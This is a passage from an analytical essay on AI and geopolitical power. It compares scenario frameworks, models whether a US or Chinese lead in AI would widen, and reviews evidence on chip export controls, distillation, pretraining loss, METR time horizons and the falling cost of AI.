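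The scenarios combine two degrees of centralization with four outcomes. In the decentralized scenarios, several actors race closely. A coalition of democracies might lead, or AGI might erase the American advantage and produce a second cold war. The United States and its adversaries might both lose power in "The Wild Frontier," or development might stop in "The Corked Bottle." In the centralized scenarios, one actor leads. The United States might regain the dominance it had in the 1990s, or China might become dominant. In "The AGI Coup," neither country keeps its power, and in "Mushroom Cloud Computing," a war halts development.

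Development tends to become centralized if it requires huge amounts of computing power, but an unexpected breakthrough could reverse this by making AGI cheap. Export controls may limit the number of developers, while open research and copied model weights increase that number. Pavel and colleagues chose centralization partly because government policy can influence it.

Pavel and colleagues call centralization a crucial determinant of the outcome, but their table does not show this. All four outcomes occur in both the centralized and the decentralized scenarios, so the number of developers is not enough to predict who gains. Much also depends on other assumptions. The democratic coalition succeeds only if the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, its companies and agencies adopt AGI quickly, its allies help to restrict chips, and developers keep AGI under control. They add that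 technical leadership might bring no geopolitical advantage if a fast follower can get the same benefits. Centralization could still make some outcomes more likely than others, but they give no probabilities.

Experts disagree sharply about how concentrated frontier AI capabilities will be. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world and published the results on July 30, 2026, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents predicted the level of concentration in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. By CFR's count, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60.

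A government that planned for the average answer would therefore be preparing for a future that few of these experts expect, which supports Sullivan and Feldman's case for considering both. But CFR suggests that some of the disagreement may have arisen because respondents understood the spread of frontier AI differently, or had different views on whether more computing power will keep producing better models. CFR and RAND also define their categories differently, so a close race between one American and one Chinese developer would count as concentrated in CFR's survey but as decentralized in RAND's scenarios.

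Respondents agreed more about governance. Their mean forecast was 32 and their median 29 on a scale where 100 meant fully coherent global rules for AI, and more than 80 percent gave a score below 50. CFR reports that respondents were not very confident in their forecasts for 2035. Because they were experts in foreign policy and related fields, their answers are better evidence of that community's uncertainty than of how AI will develop.

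### Where each framework puts pace

None of the four frameworks tries to predict when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, but pace affects all of them.

| Framework | Main factors | Main actors | Where pace enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | Course of AI, ease of catch-up and China's strategy | The United States and China, with AI companies and allies | In the question about superintelligence, where it is combined with the ceiling |
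| CNAS | Five mechanisms of gaining or losing power and four phases of competition | The United States and China | In how long each phase lasts |
| Pruet and colleagues | Force and deterrence, essential resources, and understanding of rivals | States, AI companies and small armed groups | In how much AI speeds up science and whether capabilities arrive gradually or abruptly |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralization of development and who gains power | The United States, its allies and adversaries, companies and nonstate actors | In how much time states have to adapt |

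Pruet and colleagues argue most clearly that it matters little exactly when far more capable AI arrives. They write that much of the debate over timing has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten. They consider both very short compared with the time security institutions need to change, so they think governments should start preparing now in either case.

That is a good argument for starting at once, but the date the technology arrives still affects what governments can finish beforehand. A navy that needs five years to develop countermeasures against new submarine sensors would be ready if the sensors arrived in ten years, but if they arrived in two, it would be exposed for three. A government that expected them in two years might have to rely on measures it could take quickly, such as keeping its submarines close to home.

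### What the frameworks leave unsettled

Sullivan and Feldman's question about superintelligence combines the pace of progress with its ceiling, although the two can vary independently. Rapid progress that soon stalls fits the bounded worlds fairly well, though officials might mistake its early years for progress toward superintelligence. Slow progress that eventually reaches superintelligence has no obvious place in the table. A country could sensibly follow the advice for World Eight for thirty years and then find itself in World One. Bounded AI reaches its limits "at least for a while," so any of the last four worlds might later become one of the first four.

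Sullivan and Feldman anticipate some of this criticism. They write that analysts could treat each question as a spectrum or add more questions, and that governments should revise the table as they learn more. If superintelligence became achievable, for example, governments might replace the first question with one about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous.

But each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Questions about the pace of progress, abruptness, catch-up, adoption, conversion and the ceiling would together produce 2⁶ = 64 worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, also starts with six critical uncertainties but combines them into only five contrasting scenarios, chosen to be internally coherent. Five scenarios are easier to plan for, but the government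 could then have no plan for a future outside them.

The three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it expects catching up to be. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would probably start "overnight," turning World Two into World One almost as soon as the difference mattered. China can also race in more than one way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress.

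Ignoring these links can distort the odds. If each answer has a 50 percent chance and the three are independent, World One has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Suppose instead that superintelligence would make catch-up hard in 80 percent of cases, and that China would race in 80 percent of those. The chance of World One is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 percent. An official who treated the questions as independent would underestimate the chance of the most dangerous race by more than half.

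What counts as "easy" catch-up depends on pace, because a six-month lag is a much larger gap in capability when AI is improving quickly. Sullivan and Feldman recognize part of this in their account of World Three, where they say that arriving first would matter more if progress kept compounding rapidly, no matter how easy copying was.

Export controls are one reason catching up is hard, so officials who ask whether controls would work if catching up were hard may be assuming the result the controls are supposed to produce. Sullivan and Feldman reply that policymakers can shape the future at the margins but still need to plan for what they cannot control. Pavel and colleagues concede that their scenarios have a similar problem, because centralization affects which countries gain power, but political decisions also affect centralization.

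The CFR survey suggests that a single event could change several factors at once. More than 60 percent of respondents said a serious AI accident would concentrate frontier capabilities, and more than 70 percent said it would make governance more coherent. Many also expected a binding international treaty to have both effects, although only 43 percent expected it to concentrate capabilities. CFR suggests these respondents may have been thinking of arms control agreements that limited the number of nuclear powers.

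Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong. Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds cover every combination of answers, so almost any future can be assigned to one of them afterward. Pavel and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and do not cover every possibility. As a result, neither framework gains support when one of its futures comes true. Both approaches still make sense for planning, since preparing for an event is useful even if it doesn't happen.

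Some of the scenarios' claims can be tested. Sullivan and Feldman expect investors to invest too little in frontier AI if rivals can quickly copy each advance. Large American cloud companies were already spending several hundred billion dollars a year on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Pruet and colleagues, while Chinese companies were following American models closely. This is some evidence against the claim, but investors may have expected copying to become harder, or expected to profit from running AI even if others copied the models.

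Forecasts of which world is coming can be tested too. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of frontier progress, how quickly rivals replicate new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment, and to update the odds of each world. They do not say how quickly rivals must replicate a capability for catching up to count as easy. If agencies set a threshold in advance, perhaps three months, they could later compare their forecasts with what happened. Without one, officials could cite Sullivan's estimate of a six-month lead as evidence either that catching up is easy or that it is hard.

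A government could also look for measures that help in nearly every possible future, so that it relies less on predicting which one will occur. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, prepare to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many long-term options open as it could, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. This would be a sensible minimum under deep uncertainty, but money and attention are limited. A government choosing between hardening its power grid and building another data center would still need some idea of how soon it might need each.

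## Whether a lead in AI widens or closes

In each of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, catching up is either easy or hard, but rivals could copy each new model within months and still fall further behind in wealth. Past technological leads have mostly shrunk. Britain lost its lead in machinery, and the United States its dominance in semiconductors, as other countries copied their technology and further improvements became harder to find. People who expect AI to be different point out that a country that is behind has weaker AI to help it build better AI, less experience from using AI to guide improvements, and less income from AI to spend on chips.

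In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the economist Tobias Sytsma modeled when these forces would outweigh copying. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income rather than control. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer country could turn its wealth into military or political dominance.

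### Three gaps and the income they produce

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive their technology makes each unit of labor. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much AI labor their economies use. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in their capacity to run AI. All three are natural logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.2 means the leader is 22 percent ahead and 4.6 means it is 100 times ahead.

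Together with k, the gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, they determine the gap in output per person, y. Sytsma assumes that capital receives 30 percent of income, which gives

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

If hardware limits deployment, h replaces z in this equation, because AI that a country cannot run produces nothing. The gaps then change as follows:

- technology: dx/dt = φ − ax + β·min(z, h)
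- deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρx − bz − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μy − ch

The constants φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start. The rates a, b and c describe how quickly each gap closes on its own as the follower copies, adopts and builds. Sytsma writes these rates as λ, with the opposite sign. The other terms are feedbacks. β measures how much the leader's technology improves from running more AI, ρ measures how much deployment rises as technology improves, and μ measures how strongly extra income speeds up hardware construction. τ reduces deployment when it outruns the hardware.

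Two conditions produce four cases. Capital can adjust quickly or slowly to differences in productivity, and hardware can be plentiful or scarce.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Case 1: technology and deployment reinforce each other, and investment quickly multiplies the effect | Case 2: the lead widens if extra income expands hardware fast enough |
| Slow capital | Case 3: as in Case 1, but the income gap opens later | Case 4: as in Case 2, but with longer delays |

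### When a lead reinforces itself

Case 1 gives the simplest condition. Once the head start has faded, the constants are zero, and plentiful hardware removes the limits on deployment. Two equations remain:

- dx/dt = βz − ax
- dz/dt = ρx − bz

Suppose a and b are both positive, so that each gap would shrink on its own. If the technology gap stayed at some size x, the deployment gap would settle at z = (ρ/b)x. A deployment gap of that size adds (βρ/b)x to the technology gap each year, while copying removes ax. The lead therefore widens if

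βρ > ab

Sytsma derives the same condition from the stability of the two equations, which requires −(a + b) to be negative, as it always is when a and b are positive, and ab − βρ to be positive. He works through the other cases in Appendix A and confirms that the condition also governs Case 3. Slow capital adds only a term that decays to zero, so it delays the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

In the long run, both gaps grow at the rate

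g = ½[√((a − b)² + 4βρ) − (a + b)]

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the technology gap would close by 10 percent a year on its own and the deployment gap by 20 percent, so that ab is 0.02. If the cross-feedbacks β and ρ are 0.3 and 0.1, their product is 0.03 and the gaps grow by about 3 percent a year. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the gaps shrink by nearly 4 percent a year.

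The lead in this example would widen so slowly that people could easily overlook it. A leader that starts with 20 percent more output per person would be about 40 percent ahead after 20 years, and would need more than a century to reach 100 times the follower's level. This lead meets Sytsma's mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage, which requires only that the gap be growing, but it arguably fails his verbal definition, because a follower with decades to respond has many chances to change the outcome.

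When hardware is scarce, extra income pays for chips and data centers, which allow more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. Rearranging the condition in Appendix A shows that this loop widens the lead if μ(a + β) is greater than ac. With a at 0.10, c at 0.20 and β at 0.3, μ has to exceed 0.05, which in Sytsma's calibration means spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about $410 billion a year, or a few tenths of a percent of world output. A shortage of chips can thus protect a leader instead of restraining it, but at these values only if the leader invests a far larger share of its GDP than the world did in 2025.

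### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. He then counted the runs in which the leader's output per person reached 100 times the follower's. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio over the 20 years. For comparison, American output per person in 1913 was about 1.5 times Germany's.

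| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Overall, 2,024 runs, or 51 percent, reached the hundredfold gap. About 21 percent converged. In the remaining 28 percent the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent ahead on average. Lowering the threshold to a fiftyfold gap adds only about one percentage point to the 51 percent, so few runs ended between a modest lead and an overwhelming one.

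The 51 percent depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability of a hundredfold gap. He let the technology gap range from closing at 30 percent a year to reinforcing itself at 50 percent a year, with every value equally likely. About five-eighths of the draws therefore had a positive rate, which in this model always makes the lead grow. He based the upper limit on estimates of how far automated research might speed up software progress. He assumed a fourfold speed-up, counted half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy, and guessed that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after rivals copied what they could. If only an eighth remained, the upper limit would be 25 percent a year.

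The head starts could also be very large. In the most extreme draws, the leader's advantages in technology and deployment each grew by 1 a year for two years. If capital were fast and nothing offset these advantages, they would make the leader about 55 times richer than the follower before any feedback took effect.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had technology that reinforced itself, which is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. The loop from income to hardware drove another 80, and the loop between deployment and technology drove two. If the draws were spread evenly, the technology gap tended to close on its own in about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs, and only 5 or 6 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap. These results support Sytsma's claim that an intelligence explosion is not strictly necessary for economic dominance, but they also show that his other mechanisms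 rarely produce a gap that large within 20 years.

The loop between deployment and technology is rare because a shortage of chips soon limits growing deployment, after which investment in hardware determines what happens. If hardware were unlimited, most draws would satisfy the condition for a widening lead. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while ab never exceeds 0.108 in his ranges.

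The hundredfold gap also tended to open sooner when technology reinforced itself. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years with this feedback, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it.

### Whether the follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt after the leader had become five times richer. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and hardware growth. *Ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's systems out of other markets, so the leader deploys less and learns less. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

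| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When technology reinforced itself, strong denial worked in about 25 percent of cases if the follower acted early and 12 percent if it acted at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that a weak early response generally beats a strong late one. His results support this less clearly for slower kinds of dominance. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points he tested, and at the fivefold gap, tripling the strength of denial raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. Those percentages are based on only about 80 runs.

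The contrast is partly due to how he defined the policies. Strong denial lowers the rate at which the technology gap reinforces itself by 0.06 a year, but that rate can be as high as 0.50, so the policy could hardly stop most explosions. Sabotaging the leader's data centers might have a much larger effect, but the model leaves out sabotage, alliances and war.

### How much depends on the assumptions

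The model assumes that AI can replace human labor in every task, so people are not a bottleneck and each addition to AI labor has its full effect. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, but that feedback through deployment is weaker while people still do an important share of the work. In the illustrative example, halving that feedback would cut the product of β and ρ from 0.03 to 0.015, which is below 0.02, so a lead that had been widening would close. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep many of the tasks that limit output, and if they are right, the feedback could stay weaker for decades.

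Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators want, but even failures short of a loss of control could change the result. The country that deploys AI most widely has the most to lose from a fault in it. If an accident led the leader to withdraw its systems while the follower kept its own in use, deployment would reduce the lead instead of increasing it.

Other simplifications make leads look more permanent than they might be. The model holds its rates constant for 20 years, so AI never approaches a ceiling and copying never becomes more rewarding as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if catch-up sped up as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model also omits trade in AI services, which could make the follower richer even as it fell behind.

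The model is therefore most useful for separating the conditions under which a lead would widen from those under which it would close. It offers little basis for saying which conditions hold between the United States and China. The best available evidence on that question concerns how far apart the two countries' AI models are, how China copies, and how many chips China can use.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

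Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this suggests that China has been catching up.

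Another possible explanation is that the lag in months shortened mainly because the frontier was moving faster, so the same gap in capability took less time to cover. On the same index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in late 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a gap of almost 9 points. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was similar, at 8 points. The American frontier rose by about 7 points between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, or roughly one point a month. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply about two points a month in 2026. This is a rough comparison of a few models, and the index gives a range of 140 to 153 for Qwen3-Max. But it shows how a follower's lag in months could shrink without closing the gap in capability, which is closer to what x measures.

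Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

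Such percentages are hard to interpret. If one model answers 98 percent of a test correctly and another answers 95 percent, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The gap also shrinks automatically as both models approach a perfect score. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, though it hides changes in how fast the leading models are improving.

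These figures all concern x, and the other gaps may look different. According to The Next Web, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, but China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare and government rather than to build AGI. China could therefore be behind in technology and hardware but ahead in some kinds of deployment.

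Suppose, again only for illustration, that hardware is plentiful, the United States is 22 percent ahead in technology and China is 22 percent ahead in deployment, with a at 0.10 and b at 0.20. If running AI improves technology strongly (β = 0.3) and better technology increases deployment weakly (ρ = 0.1), the equations show China taking the lead in technology after about five years and then pulling ahead in both. If the two values are swapped, the United States takes the lead in deployment after about three years. Much of the disagreement between people who stress invention and people who stress adoption could be about which of these feedbacks is stronger, and Sytsma writes that neither has an empirical precedent.

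### Distillation, theft and open weights

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, to build its Kimi K3 model. He said Moonshot had copied from Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he considered fair. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), so the public evidence is largely an accusation by a government with a stake in the matter.

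Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but cannot by itself put the follower ahead, because it requires access to the leader's model. The leading laboratory can lengthen the lag by keeping its best model private or by blocking suspicious accounts. Stealing the model's weights would get around both measures, because the thief could take even an unreleased model in full.

Even so, in Sytsma's model a single theft would close only the technology gap. The leader would still have more AI at work, and what it learned from using it would start to reopen the gap. In the illustrative case where a lead grows by 3 percent a year, erasing the technology gap once would remove about 64 percent of the lead in the long run, and the leader would need more than 30 years to regain its former advantage. If technology reinforced itself at 50 percent a year, the theft would remove about 95 percent of the lead,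 but the leader would recover it in five or six years. Theft therefore helps the follower much more against a slowly growing lead than against an explosive one, unless the follower can keep stealing.

Open weights make theft unnecessary for any country content to be a few months behind. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More countries and groups then find it worth acquiring. In the terms of his earlier model, open weights and falling costs raise *a*, the rate at which the technology gap closes on its own. They affect *c* less, because downloading a model does not provide the data centers needed to run it.

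### Chips and the November 2026 rule

The American lead is clearest in hardware. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal. But Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

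American export controls try to slow the follower, whereas Sytsma's interventions try to slow the leader, so his success rates don't show whether the controls work. In his equations, controls would lower a and c, and gaps would close more slowly. In the illustrative case where the lead was shrinking, ab was 0.02 and the product of cross-feedbacks was 0.01. Halving a from 0.10 to 0.05 would reduce ab to 0.01, equal to that product, and the lead would stop shrinking. Controls could therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but only where copying and feedback were already fairly evenly matched.

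The controls have not been consistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its review of license applications to sell some advanced chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement that dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. As part of his accusation in July, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

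The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses renting by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

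The Chinese developer Moonshot quickly dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot trains its models on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers. It now expects a year between major models instead of the usual six months, Reuters reported in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

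The delay could have a substantial effect on the gap without being decisive. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Other things being equal, the delay would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, turning a lag of four months into seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models. But Moonshot might use the longer interval to make each model a bigger improvement, and a rival with its own chips could replace it as China's leading developer.

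It is too early to attribute these delays to the rule alone. The Reuters report appeared a week after the rule took effect and relied on unnamed sources. American companies were also making distillation harder at the time, and GLM-5.5 was still in training when its planned release month arrived. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, but says Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. Providers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or cut off access, so some Chinese companies may still be using the computing power the rule is meant to deny them.

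## How fast AI is advancing and how fast it is being used

Export controls limit how many chips a country has, but the value of those chips depends on how quickly AI improves and how widely the country uses it. As of late 2026, AI companies' figures show very rapid improvement, while surveys of American firms show a gradual increase in use. People who expect a small lead to be decisive emphasize the rapid improvement, while those who expect power to depend on adoption emphasize the gradual increase in use.

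### What OpenAI's loss figures show

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The figures are given as *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss to set shared safety standards.

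Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI has become more capable seven times as fast, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.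 A government that tracked only the loss of its rivals' models would have missed most of the progress in those years.

In 2026 the measure may have the opposite fault. OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend, but two broad indices of capability have not. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

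The acceleration could also be a one-time recovery. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Averaged over those two years and the following nine months, the fall in loss was about 0.06 a year, rather than 0.156. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved sharply in 2026, but only weakly suggest that the models will keep improving at that rate.

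### One acceleration or a series of them

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that includes comments on the METR report, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at different times, because of large-scale reinforcement learning. If progress at the frontier had doubled in speed twice, it would now be four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

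Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, possibly because recent training has not focused on such conditions.

Whether the pace of progress doubles once or repeatedly matters a great deal for the view that a small lead is decisive. After a single doubling, a six-month lead stays equal to a year of progress at the old speed. Repeated doublings would make it equal to two years, then four. METR leans at least partly toward repeated doublings, because it thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

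### Long tasks, real work and judgment

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the AI runs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The experts are new to each project, so they work more slowly than employees who know it well.

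In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon, the human completion time of tasks that AI completes half the time, had doubled about every 196 days over the full study period and every 131 days since 2023. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

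A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By May 2026 the best models could do nearly every task in METR's collection, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations,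 its staff considered none of them useful. This matters for an intelligence explosion because deciding what to test is part of AI research.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI performs in their own work, and the results are weaker than those on benchmarks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), by November OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

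The results look much worse at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from benchmark scores to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models in September. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

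Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If a tenth of real tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam also compares actual use with an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is probably too large for either problem to explain entirely. The gap is a particular problem for the *AI 2027* scenario, because the scenario relies on expert, lightly regulated users like OpenAI and Google.

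An unreliable agent can still speed up research if its work is easy to check. Repeated attempts help, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With a success rate of 46 percent, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 84 percent of the time. But METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repetition could not have raised its success rate on those tasks much above two-thirds.

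### The falling price of a given score

Older AI capabilities are rapidly becoming cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. The table converts their comparisons into the time each price took to fall by 90 percent, assuming that "times faster" refers to logarithmic rates.

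| Technology | Implied fall in price per year | Time for the price to fall by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a given score | 92% | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 3.6 years |
| Computing power | 35% | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 16 years |
| Electricity | 5% | 48 years |

Some costs have fallen faster than the average. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) cites the cost of scoring 75 percent on a science exam, which fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026. This was roughly a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

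TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not average prices. These estimates therefore don't show what users spend. People often respond to cheaper AI by buying better AI and more of it. Some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, according to Udinmwen.

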